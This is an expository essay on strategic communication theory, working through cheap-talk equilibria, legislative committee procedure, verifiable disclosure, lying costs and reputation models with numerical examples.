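# How much a biased expert can tell a deciding committee: cheap talk, legislative procedure and AI advisers

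## Background: an informed expert, a deciding body and a gap between their goals

Advice often comes from people who know more than their listeners and want something slightly different. Game theorists call this situation strategic communication, and they mainly ask how much such an expert can convey when the listener knows about the difference. In a standard example, from *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987), a legislature has to decide how far to change its farm subsidies. Farmers' income depends on the subsidy and on things the legislature can't control, such as the weather. An agriculture committee whose members favour farmers has held hearings and assigned staff to the problem, so it knows how income from other sources will change, while the full chamber does not. The chamber wants a subsidy that only makes up for what farmers lose elsewhere,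 but the committee wants farmers to come out somewhat ahead.

Suppose the committee learns that a bad year is coming and proposes a large increase in subsidies. The chamber knows that the committee would like the outlook to seem worse than it is, and that it might have proposed much the same bill in a middling year, so it learns little from the large request. It would learn more from a request for a small increase, because a committee friendly to farmers has few reasons to ask for so little unless farmers are doing well. The chamber can't work out the exact outlook from either bill, so it sets the subsidy without fully knowing the conditions farmers face. This hurts the committee too, because in some bad years farmers get less than even the chamber would have granted had it known the facts.

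Observers of Congress noticed the problem long before anyone modeled it. In a 1966 study of the House Appropriations Committee that Gilligan and Krehbiel quote, Richard Fenno remarked that a subcommittee chairman's reputation for expertise was an asset he could manipulate on the floor.

### The parts of the model

The *state*, written θ, is the fact that the expert knows and the deciding body does not. It is measured on the same scale as the decision, so θ is the decision the deciding body would take if it knew everything. In the farm case, θ is the subsidy change that would exactly offset the movement in other income. The expert observes θ and sends a *message* to the deciding body, which then takes an *action*, written a. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the actions the two sides want. The deciding body wants a to equal θ, and the expert wants a to equal θ + b. Both sides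 know b and start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is.

The usual way to put a number on disappointment is to square the miss:

- the deciding body loses (a − θ)²
- the expert loses (a − θ − b)²

Because the losses are squared, a miss twice as large hurts four times as much. Gilligan and Krehbiel write these payoffs in terms of the final change in farm income, which is the subsidy change p plus the change ω from all other sources. The chamber wants that sum to be zero, and the committee wants it to equal some positive number. Setting a = p, θ = −ω and b equal to that number turns their formulas into the two above. A convenient case for comparing procedures has a state equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.1.

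A message can be a bill rather than a sentence, as in the farm example. As long as the chamber can rewrite the bill freely, the bill's only effect is to convey information.

In the legislative papers, the committee is the *expert*, and the parent chamber, which those papers call the floor, decides. This can be confusing because in ordinary speech a committee is often the body that decides, as a hiring panel does after it hears from referees. Game theorists outside political science call the expert the "sender" and the deciding body the "receiver". Gilligan and Krehbiel treat the floor as one player with one set of wishes, as if a stable majority spoke for everyone, which is a significant simplification for a body that votes.

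*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of graduate lecture notes on cheap talk, defines an *equilibrium* as a set of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions. First, in every state the expert sends a message that leads to the action it most prefers among those that any message could bring about. Second, after every message the deciding body takes the action that is best given what it now believes. Third, those beliefs follow from how the expert actually behaves, by the rules of probability, so the deciding body may be uncertain but is not systematically fooled.

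Complete honesty fails this test in the numerical case. If the deciding body takes every report at face value and the true state is 0.3, an honest report produces the action 0.3. The expert wants 0.4 and so loses 0.01. If the expert reports 0.4 instead, the action is 0.4 and the expert loses nothing. The expert will therefore exaggerate, so the deciding body is wrong to take the reports at face value. Subtracting 0.1 from every report doesn't help, because the expert then has reason to add 0.2.

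At the other extreme is an equilibrium that always exists, which economists call *babbling*. The expert's messages are unrelated to the state, the deciding body ignores them, and neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. As Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, babbling is an equilibrium even when the two sides want exactly the same thing, although an honest equilibrium exists in that case too. Between babbling and full honesty are equilibria in which the expert reveals only which interval the state falls in.

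### Two kinds of loss

A bad outcome can come from ignorance or from disagreement, and the squared payoffs let us separate the two. For example, suppose the bias is 0.1 and only two states are possible, 0.3 and 0.7, each with probability one half. If the expert has said nothing useful, the deciding body does best to choose 0.5.

| State θ | Action a | Deciding body loses (a − θ)² | Expert loses (a − θ − 0.1)² |
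|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

On average the deciding body loses 0.04 and the expert loses 0.05. Both lose 0.04 because the decision rests on imprecise knowledge, and this is the *informational loss*. The expert's extra 0.01, which equals b², is the *distributional loss*. Only the expert bears it, because the average outcome is where the deciding body wants it. If the deciding body learned the state, the informational loss would disappear, but the expert would still lose 0.01.

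The same split holds with more than two states. Multiplying out the expert's loss gives (a − θ)² − 2b(a − θ) + b². A deciding body that is free to choose picks the average of the states it still considers possible, so its errors average to zero and the middle term drops out. The expert's expected loss is therefore the deciding body's expected loss plus b². Wolitzky concludes that, before anyone knows the state, both sides rank equilibria in the same order and prefer the one that leaves less uncertainty, even though they disagree over policy.

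If the state is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12. A deciding body that learns nothing loses about 0.083, and an expert with a bias of 0.1 loses about 0.093. If the deciding body knew the state and acted on it, it would lose nothing and the expert would lose 0.01. At this bias, the expert loses roughly eight times as much from the deciding body's ignorance as from their disagreement.

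Before learning the state, the expert would sign a binding promise to tell the truth if that were possible, since the alternative may be babbling. After learning the state, the same expert wants to shade the report. Crawford notes that being unable to make such a promise can leave the expert worse off. Here, the expert's expected loss is 0.093 under babbling and 0.01 under the promise.

Either the expert or the deciding body can bear the distributional loss. If the average outcome were at the expert's preferred point, the deciding body would bear the b² instead of the expert. A rule that stops the floor from amending bills can shift the loss to the deciding body in this way while also letting more information through, so the two losses need separate names.

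### What the speaker is able to do

*Cheap talk* is communication in which messages are free to send, not binding and impossible to verify. Crawford describes a sender who feels no discomfort at lying, cannot be punished for it afterwards and cannot commit in advance to telling the truth. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the theory, sometimes drastically.

In models of *verifiable disclosure*, which go back to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, the speaker can show evidence and may withhold information but may not lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) borrows a formal version of this rule from Milgrom and Roberts, in which a message names a set of states that must include the true one. For example, the speaker may say "Farm income will fall by between 5 and 20 per cent" if the real figure is 12, but not if it is 3.

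That restriction can lead the expert to reveal everything it knows. Suppose the agriculture committee can either show the chamber audited farm accounts or stay silent. When need is at its greatest, the committee gains by showing the accounts. The chamber therefore infers from silence that need is below that level, so a committee facing the next-greatest need also does better to show its accounts. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of need, until silence can only mean that farmers are doing as well as they possibly could. According to Kartik (2008), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, when the conflict of interest is large, verifiable disclosure ends in full revelation, whereas cheap talk ends in babbling. The speaker does not always gain from having verifiable messages. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* describes some settings where every equilibrium with such messages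 is better for the speaker than every cheap-talk equilibrium, and others where every one is worse.

Costly signalling is credible because the signal is costly to send, whereas cheap talk relies on shared interests alone. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, the classic case of costly signalling, a degree takes able workers less effort than it takes others, so holding one can indicate ability. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, observes that workers and employers in that model want such different things that the cost is essential, and employers would ignore costless claims of talent.

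Lying can itself hurt the expert. Kartik's examples are an audit that may catch the lie, the work of doctoring the figures, and a dislike of lying. His model adds to the expert's loss a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, multiplied by a number k. At k = 0 the model is cheap talk, and as k becomes very large, reports come close to the truth. In between, almost every expert claims a higher state than the true one and bears the penalty, even though the receiver expects the exaggeration and discounts it. An honest expert would do worse, because the receiver would discount the honest claim too. Most real advice probably falls in this range, which matters for any result that assumes lying carries no penalty.

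The remaining possibility is that the expert can commit in advance to a reporting rule and must follow it whatever the facts turn out to be. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*, after work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. An example in Wolitzky's notes shows how commitment helps the expert. There are two equally likely states, 1 and 2. The deciding body can choose 0, 1 or 2, and the expert wants the highest number. The deciding body will choose 1 or 2 only if it is at least three-quarters sure that the number matches the state, and otherwise it chooses 0. An expert who can commit promises to report 2 whenever the state is 2 and one time in three when the state is 1, and to report 1 otherwise. A report of 2 then leaves the deciding body exactly three-quarters sure that the state is 2, so it chooses 2. The expert gets 5/3 on average. Without commitment the expert can get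 at most 1, because if one message reliably brought a better result than the others, the expert would always send it and the deciding body would stop believing it.

Commitment can also be partial. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022), the speaker can commit to which questions an investigation will cover but not to reporting the findings honestly, which fairly describes many commissioned studies. Frechette (2017) presents a laboratory design that varies the degree of commitment. The sender chooses a reporting rule, learns the facts, and may then secretly revise the rule. The experimenter sets the probability that the original rule, rather than the revised one, determines the message. If that probability is zero and the sender may say anything, the game is cheap talk.

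The outcome also depends on whether the deciding body can commit in advance to a response. In cheap talk it cannot, so it chooses whatever looks best after hearing the message. When it can commit, by handing over the decision or giving up the right to amend, Wolitzky treats the situation as delegation, and more outcomes are possible.

### Where the ideas came from

In 1960 Thomas Schelling observed that the effect of talk depends on whether interests coincide or conflict. Two people trying to meet in a strange city can agree on a place with a word, but two players whose gains are each other's losses have no reason to believe anything they hear. According to Wolitzky, the cases between these extremes prompted the founding paper, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which worked out what an expert with a moderate bias can convey. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey had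 circulated a related model in 1981 but did not publish it until 2007. Sobel's *Giving and Receiving Advice* (2013) surveys the later literature.

Gilligan and Krehbiel brought the theory into the study of legislatures in 1987. They used Crawford and Sobel's model for the case where the floor may amend freely, and added two decisions made before any advice is given. The floor chooses its amendment procedure, and the committee chooses whether to spend the resources needed to become expert. They wanted to explain why the US House of Representatives, whose majority controls its own rules, had so often agreed to limit its power to amend committee bills. They proposed that a majority may accept such limits in order to be better informed.

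## How much a biased expert can credibly say

If listeners take an expert's reports at face value, the expert will add its bias to them, so fully honest reporting can't be sustained when the state can take any value on a scale. Experts who exaggerate in this way rarely mention their own preferences. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who favors military intervention more than the president does, and so describes the conflict as more serious than it is. Vaguer reports can still be credible, and Crawford and Sobel worked out how vague they have to be.

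### Two words

In the running case, the state is spread evenly over 0 to 1 and the expert's bias is 0.1. If the expert says only "low" or "high", the obvious dividing line, 0.5, doesn't hold. With that line, the deciding body would choose the middle of each half, 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". But an expert who sees 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would say "high" even though the state is below the line. It would do the same for any state between 0.4 and 0.5.

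A line holds only if an expert who sees exactly that state is indifferent between the two words. Call it t. The deciding body chooses t/2 after "low" and (t + 1)/2 after "high". The expert wants t + b, and because squared losses are symmetric it is indifferent only when t + b lies halfway between the two actions:

t + b = ½ [ t/2 + (t + 1)/2 ], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

At a bias of 0.1 the line falls at 0.3. "Low" now means a state between 0 and 0.3 and leads to the action 0.15, while "high" means a state between 0.3 and 1 and leads to 0.65. An expert who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either action. An expert who sees 0.25 wants 0.35 and does better with "low". One who sees 0.35 wants 0.45 and does better with "high". So the expert never gains by switching words, and the deciding body understands both words correctly.

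### Any number of intervals

With more words, the same reasoning applies at every boundary. Let the boundaries run from t₀ = 0 up to t_N = 1, so that there are N intervals. After each message the deciding body chooses the midpoint of the interval, and an expert who sees exactly tᵢ has to be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

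Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length x, the lengths are x, x + 4b, x + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

Nx + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. At b = 0.1 that expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the expert can use at most two informative words. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) solves the same kind of equation for the boundaries themselves. In the notation used here, the solution is tᵢ = i/N − 2bi(N − i). The term i/N alone would divide the scale into equal parts, and the second term lowers every interior boundary.

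The deciding body's expected loss follows from the lengths. The state falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and its variance within that interval is L²/12, so the interval contributes L³/12. Adding these up over intervals that grow by 4b gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the deciding body would lose if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. Adding an interval shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total falls exactly when the extra interval meets the condition for existing, so a finer partition is an improvement whenever it is possible.

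At b = 0.1 the informational loss is about 0.031, of which 0.002 comes from the interval from 0 to 0.3 and 0.029 from the interval from 0.3 to 1. The loss is 0.083 when the deciding body learns nothing, so using two words removes more than 60 per cent of it. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the vagueness of "high", which covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

At b = 0.04 an equilibrium with four intervals exists, because 2bN(N − 1) is 0.96, which is less than 1. The first interval has length 1/4 − 6 × 0.04 = 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the deciding body chooses 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755. Its expected loss is 0.0132, only slightly below the 0.0135 in the equilibrium with three intervals.

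| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Deciding body's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |

The expert's expected loss exceeds the deciding body's by b² in every row. For small biases, the deciding body's loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. The number of messages grows much more slowly than the bias shrinks. Even at a bias of 0.01, the highest message covers more than a quarter of the scale.

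A cleverer code, such as one word for both very low and very high states and another for the middle, can't be an equilibrium. For any two actions the expert can bring about, there is a state at which the expert is indifferent between them. Below that state the expert prefers the lower action, and above it the higher one, so the states that lead to each action form an unbroken interval. The two actions must also lie at least 2b apart. The deciding body takes the lower action only when the state is no higher than the indifferent state, so the lower action can't exceed that state. It therefore falls short of what the expert wants there by at least b, and the higher action must overshoot by the same amount. Only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1 at that spacing.

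Crawford and Sobel proved a version of this for a broad class of payoffs and distributions, in which the intervals need not grow by a constant amount. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that partition equilibria exist, gave a counterexample, and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. It covers a single round of direct communication, and adding noise or a mediator can sometimes let the expert convey more information.

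### Why the unwelcome reports are the precise ones

In every row of the table, the low intervals are short and the high ones long. An expert with an upward bias who sees a state just below a boundary is tempted to use the higher word. It uses the lower word only if the higher one would produce an action even further from the one it wants, so the upper interval has to be long enough to put its midpoint far above the boundary. At b = 0.1, an expert who sees 0.29 wants an action of 0.39. Saying "high" would produce 0.65, which is 0.26 too high, while saying "low" produces 0.15, which is 0.24 too low, so it says "low".

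The vagueness of "high" therefore keeps the expert from overusing it. "Low" can be more precise, because an expert who wants a high action has little reason to say it falsely. So the chamber in the farm example learns more from a request for a small subsidy than from a request for a large one. If the expert wanted a low action instead, the high reports would be the precise ones.

As the bias grows, the boundary 1/2 − 2b moves down, reaching zero at b = 1/4. With that bias, an expert who sees the lowest possible state wants the deciding body to choose 0.25. The deciding body would choose 0 if the expert told it the truth and 0.5 if the expert told it nothing useful, and both are equally far from 0.25. With any larger bias, even an expert who sees the lowest state would rather leave the deciding body ignorant, so no expert is willing to say "low" and hearing "high" conveys no information.

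Communication fails here even though the two sides still share substantial interests. Both want higher actions in higher states, and both would gain if the deciding body knew the state. With a bias of 0.25, the expert's expected loss would then fall from 0.146 under babbling to 0.063.

### Choosing among the equilibria

The formulas give the maximum number of intervals, but equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. At b = 0.1 there are two equilibria, babbling and the one with "low" and "high". At b = 0.04 there are four. Sobel (2007) states in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that, under a regularity condition, there is exactly one equilibrium partition for each number of intervals up to the maximum, and both sides' expected payoffs rise with that number. The uniform case satisfies the condition.

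Before the expert learns the state, both sides would pick the finest partition, which at b = 0.1 cuts the expert's expected loss from 0.093 under babbling to 0.041. Applied work usually assumes that people play this equilibrium. But the expert speaks after learning the state, and by then it may prefer to babble. An expert who sees 0.4 wants a decision of 0.5, which is what an uninformed deciding body would choose, whereas saying "high" leads to 0.65. For every state between 0.225 and 0.475, the expert would rather be ignored. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, therefore find the shared advantage beforehand an unconvincing reason to select the finest partition.

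Some equilibria differ only in which words carry which meaning, and that difference is harmless. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a white house, which is "blanche" in Paris and "biały" in Warsaw. Dean remarks that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams. The important difference between equilibria is how much the words convey.

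Game theorists often rule out implausible equilibria by restricting what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. This doesn't work for cheap talk, because the choice of message doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. A babbling expert can therefore choose at random among all possible messages, so that none is unexpected.

In 1993 Joseph Farrell proposed instead that an expert can always coin a new phrase, and that listeners should believe it if the experts it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. His test rejects any equilibrium in which an expert could make such an announcement. This test is too strict. In the "low" and "high" equilibrium at b = 0.1, suppose the expert announces that the state is above 0.633. A deciding body that believed this would choose about 0.817, and only experts who see a state above 0.633 prefer that to 0.65. The announcement is therefore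 credible by Farrell's standard, and the equilibrium is rejected. Chen and colleagues note that in the uniform case, whenever there are several equilibria, the test rejects all of them.

Their own criterion looks only at the expert who sees the lowest state. Would it gain by proving what it knows, if it somehow could? An equilibrium in which it would not gain satisfies what they call *no incentive to separate*. At b = 0.1 and a state of 0, the expert wants 0.1:

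- Under babbling it gets 0.5, and proving the truth would get it 0, which is closer. Babbling fails.
- With "low" and "high" it gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is. This equilibrium passes.

The criterion can accept one equilibrium and reject another that is nearly the same. At b = 0.04, the expert in state 0 wants an action of 0.04. With three intervals the lowest action is 0.087, which is further from 0.04 than 0 is. With four intervals it is 0.005, which is slightly closer than 0, so only the four-interval partition passes. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the regularity condition, only the finest partition passes.

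The reason for judging an equilibrium by the lowest state alone is that an expert with an upward bias normally wants to appear to have seen a higher state, so listeners have little reason to doubt a claim that the state is as low as it can be. Sometimes the expert can also prove that the state is no higher than some limit. Chen and colleagues describe a committee that meets behind closed doors and wants the public to think it deliberated for a long time. When it comes out, it proves that it deliberated no longer than it was in the room, but it can't prove that it deliberated the whole time, because it could have stayed there after finishing. Adding evidence of this kind to the model eliminates exactly the equilibria that fail the criterion.

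Chen and colleagues also consider two small changes to the model. In the first, there is a small chance that the expert is honest and a small chance that the deciding body is credulous. In the second, lying has a small cost. As either change shrinks to zero, the equilibria that remain satisfy the criterion, provided that the expert never makes a lower claim after seeing a higher state. For the second version, they also assume that higher claims never lead to lower actions. Some such condition is necessary, at least in the first version, because when states, messages and actions are finite in number, every equilibrium of the original game can be reached as a limit if the expert may make lower claims in higher states.

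Gordon and colleagues assume that both sides know "high" is above "low", that the expert never uses a lower word for a higher state, and that the deciding body never answers a higher word with a lower action. Suppose that at b = 0.1 the expert always says "high", which would ordinarily be babbling. The deciding body chooses 0.5. If it heard "low", it would have to attribute the word to the bottom of the scale and choose 0. An expert who sees a state below 0.15 therefore now prefers "low" and starts using it. The deciding body adjusts its two actions to 0.075 and 0.575, the expert moves the dividing line to 0.225, and the next adjustment takes it to about 0.26. Each round halves the line's distance from 0.3. A line that starts above 0.3 moves down toward it.

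Their general result is that under the regularity condition, and with enough messages, repeated best responses converge on the finest partition from any starting point. Repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better than some alternative, and are sometimes worse, can also lead to that partition. Only the highest messages stay in use. An expert with a bias of 0.1 and ten messages, ranked from lowest to highest, ends up using only the ninth and tenth, and the ninth means a state between 0 and 0.3.

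Other approaches give similar results. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, looks for equilibria that players return to after a small disturbance. If the expert's bias is upward and some other conditions hold, this method selects an equilibrium with the largest number of actions. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, the expert can also destroy some of its own money as a signal. If beliefs are restricted strongly enough, only the most informative equilibrium remains as the amount the expert may burn shrinks to zero.

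These results make the finest partition a reasonable prediction for people who share a language and have time to adjust to each other. They don't show that a committee will start listening to an adviser again once it has stopped. It seems safest to treat the finest partition as an upper limit on what direct cheap talk can convey under the model's assumptions.

### Coarser questions and questions with several parts

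Some of the pessimism comes from letting the state take any value, so that the expert can shade a report very slightly. Wolitzky considers four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an expert who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4. With a bias of 0.1, the expert does better by telling the truth, because its preferred outcome of 0.1 is closer to 0 than to the 0.25 that the smallest available lie would produce. So an expert can be fully honest if the possible states are far enough apart, here at least twice the bias, but not if the steps between them become too fine.

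A biased expert can also credibly say more when the question has several parts. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and knows what each is worth to a buyer, who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer wouldn't believe a claim that both goods are excellent. But the seller can credibly say which is better, because praising one good means ranking the other below it. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Wolitzky warns that such equilibria may be fragile. The seller is honest only because it doesn't care which good it sells, and with even a small private reason to prefer selling one, it could recommend that one whether or not it was better.

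### When lying has a price

Kartik also solves his model of lying costs for the uniform case, with a penalty of k times the square of the distance between the claim and the truth. The top of the scale limits how much an exaggerating expert can reveal. Below some dividing line, an expert makes a slightly higher claim for each higher state, so the deciding body can infer the truth. But each claim has to be inflated enough to stand apart from those below it, so claims eventually reach the top of the scale, and above the line every expert claims 1.

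With a bias of 0.1 and k = 0.25, the line is at about 0.62 in Kartik's equations. An expert who sees 0.3 claims roughly 0.61, and the deciding body correctly infers 0.3. If the expert had honestly claimed 0.3, the deciding body would have taken the state to be about 0.09. An expert who sees a state above 0.62 always claims 1, and the deciding body chooses 0.81.

The deciding body's expected loss is about 0.0045, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk. The expert's total loss is also lower, at 0.033 instead of 0.041, even though it includes an average of about 0.019 in penalties. An expert might therefore welcome a penalty on its own exaggeration, even though it will keep exaggerating and being penalized. This result depends on the numbers, and Kartik doesn't claim that it holds for every penalty.

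Low reports are still precise and high ones vague, but there is no longer a fixed limit at a bias of 1/4. Kartik shows that the expert can convey nothing in equilibrium, with everyone claiming the highest state, only if the bias is at least k + 1/4. When k is close to zero, experts can divide into the same intervals as under cheap talk while all claiming the highest state, so the deciding body has to tell them apart by how they phrase the claim.

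An expert may have reason not to exaggerate wildly even without a fine or a bad conscience. If the deciding body might be credulous, a wild exaggeration could lead it to take an action that is too high even for the expert. Kartik shows that when the body is credulous with probability q, this risk works like a penalty for lying with k = q/(1 − q), except that the penalty is smallest when the expert claims its own preferred action instead of the truth. If one listener in five is credulous, k = 0.25.

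Kartik's real-world example is the stock analyst whose firm has an underwriting relationship with the company under review. Such analysts inflate their recommendations, but their pay and reputation also depend on accuracy. This inflation is hard to explain with cheap talk alone, because words in that model have no fixed meaning to inflate. Costs of lying may also help explain why people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts.

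### When the expert has to find out first

So far the expert has known the state from the start. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015), the expert begins as ignorant as the deciding body and pays to investigate. It chooses how finely to divide up the possibilities, and the deciding body can't observe this choice. Pei proves that if the expert settles on one plan of research, it passes on everything it learns. If it had paid to distinguish two cases but sent the same message in both, it could have saved money by skipping that part of the research and sending the same messages.

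The argument requires that the expert can always do a coarser investigation and that a coarser one always takes fewer resources. It also requires that the deciding body cannot see how much research the expert has done. If it could, doing less research might change how it responded, and the expert might then acquire information that it would not fully share. Even if the expert shares everything it learned, the deciding body may still be poorly informed, because the expert may have learned less.

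In the uniform case, Pei assumes that the cost of an investigation is proportional to how much it would help someone who acted on it. An investigation that divides the possible states into intervals of lengths L₁ to L_N costs c(1 − L₁³ − … − L_N³). Pei's equilibrium condition then implies that neighbouring intervals differ in length by 4b/(1 − 12c). If research is free, the difference is the familiar 4b. At b = 0.1 and c = 0.01, it is about 0.45, which moves the boundary between "low" and "high" from 0.3 to 0.27. A small research cost therefore makes advice slightly less informative.

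When c is above 1/12, the formula turns negative, and high reports can become more precise than low ones. At b = 0.1 and c = 0.15, for example, the intervals run from 0 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. This can happen because research that splits the scale evenly costs more than research that splits it unevenly. An expert with an upward bias would like to lower the boundary so that "high" covers more states, but lowering it from 0.75 makes the split more even and the research more expensive. If research is costly enough, the added expense outweighs the expert's gain from a lower boundary.

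Pei reports that the reversal also appears with other cost functions, but with this one it occurs only under rather strange conditions. Good information reduces the deciding body's loss by (1 − L₁³ − … − L_N³)/12, so when c is above 1/12, the research costs more than it is worth to the deciding body. The expert does the research anyway because the deciding body expects it to and will act on whatever the expert says. In the example with c = 0.15, the expert loses about 0.131 in total, including the cost of research. If nobody expected it to investigate, it could babble and lose 0.093.

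## When nobody knows how the expert is biased

The partitions worked out so far hold only if the deciding body knows the size and direction of the expert's bias, and often it doesn't. An investor may not know whether an analyst's employer profits from a favorable report, and a minister may not know whether a new adviser shares the government's aims. Each piece of advice is then evidence about both the state and the expert's motives, and an expert who expects to advise again has to consider both.

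### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how one person comes to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The expert is either a friend, who wants what the deciding body wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Accurate advice builds the expert's reputation, and at some point an enemy may gain more by using that reputation to mislead the deciding body than by preserving it.

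A two-round example shows when an enemy does better by waiting to lie. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert sees which. The deciding body picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its error times that round's stake. The expert is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the body loses. The body starts out 80 per cent sure that the expert is a friend, and it learns the true state after each round. The first stake is 1 and the second is 10.

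In the last round an enemy has no reason to protect its reputation, so it lies. A body that is still 80 per cent sure the expert is a friend chooses 0.8 after hearing "1" and 0.2 after hearing "0". If the expert is an enemy, that choice misses by 0.8 and the body loses 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. A body that has already caught the enemy lying ignores it, chooses 0.5 and loses 2.5.

Now take the first round, and suppose the body expects the truth from either kind of expert, so that it takes the report at face value. The enemy can compare two plans:

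- telling the truth now and lying later gains 0 + 6.4 = 6.4
- lying now gains 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

So the enemy tells the truth. With stakes s₁ and s₂ and an initial belief p of at least one half, early honesty pays when p²s₂ is at least s₁ + s₂/4, or

s₁ ≤ (p² − 1/4) s₂

The upper limit on the first stake is zero at p = 0.5, 39 per cent of the second stake at p = 0.8, and 56 per cent at p = 0.9. The more the body already trusts an enemy, the more reason the enemy has to wait before exploiting that trust.

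Above the limit, the enemy sometimes lies in the first round, and at p = 0.8 it always does if the first stake is at least 1.25 times the second. The table shows three ways to divide the same total stake.

| Stakes, first and second | Enemy's first answer | Belief that the expert is a friend after a correct first answer | Body's expected loss over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | always true | 0.80 | 1.60 |
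| 5.5 and 5.5 | false 83% of the time | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 10 and 1 | always false | 1.00 | 1.65 |

In the first row, the body learns nothing about the expert from a correct answer, because a friend and an enemy would both give it. More small rounds wouldn't help much. An enemy would tell the truth through as many as twelve rounds with a stake of 1 if a round with a stake of 10 followed, and the body would still be only 80 per cent sure that the expert was a friend. In the last row, a single correct answer proves that the expert is a friend, but the body has to risk the large decision to find out.

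Real experts also make honest mistakes, and Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque added these to Sobel's model in 1992. Suppose the expert's own information is right three times out of four, and that friends report what they believe and enemies report the opposite. A correct answer then raises the body's belief that the expert is a friend from 0.80 to 0.92, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.57. One error therefore no longer proves that the expert is an enemy, and a friend can lose credibility through bad luck.

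### When a friend has reason to lie

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether friends would tell the truth, as Sobel had assumed. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist, because a racist would also oppose the policy, and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action even though she cares only about good policy, now and later. Morris also mentions a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

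In his model, the well-meaning expert has the same preferences as the deciding body. The biased expert, such as a financial adviser trying to unload surplus stock, always wants the highest possible action. The state is again 0 or 1, the expert's evidence is imperfect, and the body sees the state after acting.

Suppose the evidence is right three times in four, the body is 80 per cent sure that the expert means well, and it expects a well-meaning expert to report honestly and a biased one always to say "1". Bayes' rule then gives the expert's new reputation:

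- 1.00 after saying "0", whether or not that was right
- 0.75 after saying "1" and being right
- 0.50 after saying "1" and being wrong

Morris proves that in every equilibrium where advice conveys any information, saying "1" lowers the expert's reputation even when it is correct, and saying "0" raises it even when it is wrong. For example, if a well-meaning expert correctly reports a state of 1 three times in four and a biased one always reports it, a correct "1" raises the chance that the expert is biased from 20 to 25 per cent.

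A well-meaning expert whose evidence points to 1 must weigh a worse decision now against less influence later. With these numbers, and a biased expert who cares equally about both decisions, the well-meaning expert stays honest as long as the second decision matters to them no more than about 34 times as much as the first. If the body starts out only 50 per cent sure that the expert is well-meaning, the limit is about 12. These ratios are large, so one later decision will seldom make a well-meaning expert lie about a serious matter. The temptation is greater on minor questions, especially for an expert who hopes to influence major ones.

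Once well-meaning experts start saying "0" against their evidence, the body learns less from "0" and reacts to it less. A false "0" then does less damage, which makes it more tempting still. Morris shows that if the later decision is important enough, every equilibrium in the first round is babbling. The well-meaning expert wants so badly to distinguish itself from the biased one that the body can learn nothing from either.

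Keeping track of an expert's reputation can still help the deciding body. A biased expert may moderate its advice to preserve its influence, and the body may learn which kind of expert it has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters. When the first decision matters more than the second, an honest equilibrium exists and the body gains from keeping track. When the second matters so much that the first round of advice is babbling, meaning it carries no information, the body gets neither benefit. It would have done better to give the second decision to someone who hadn't seen the first.

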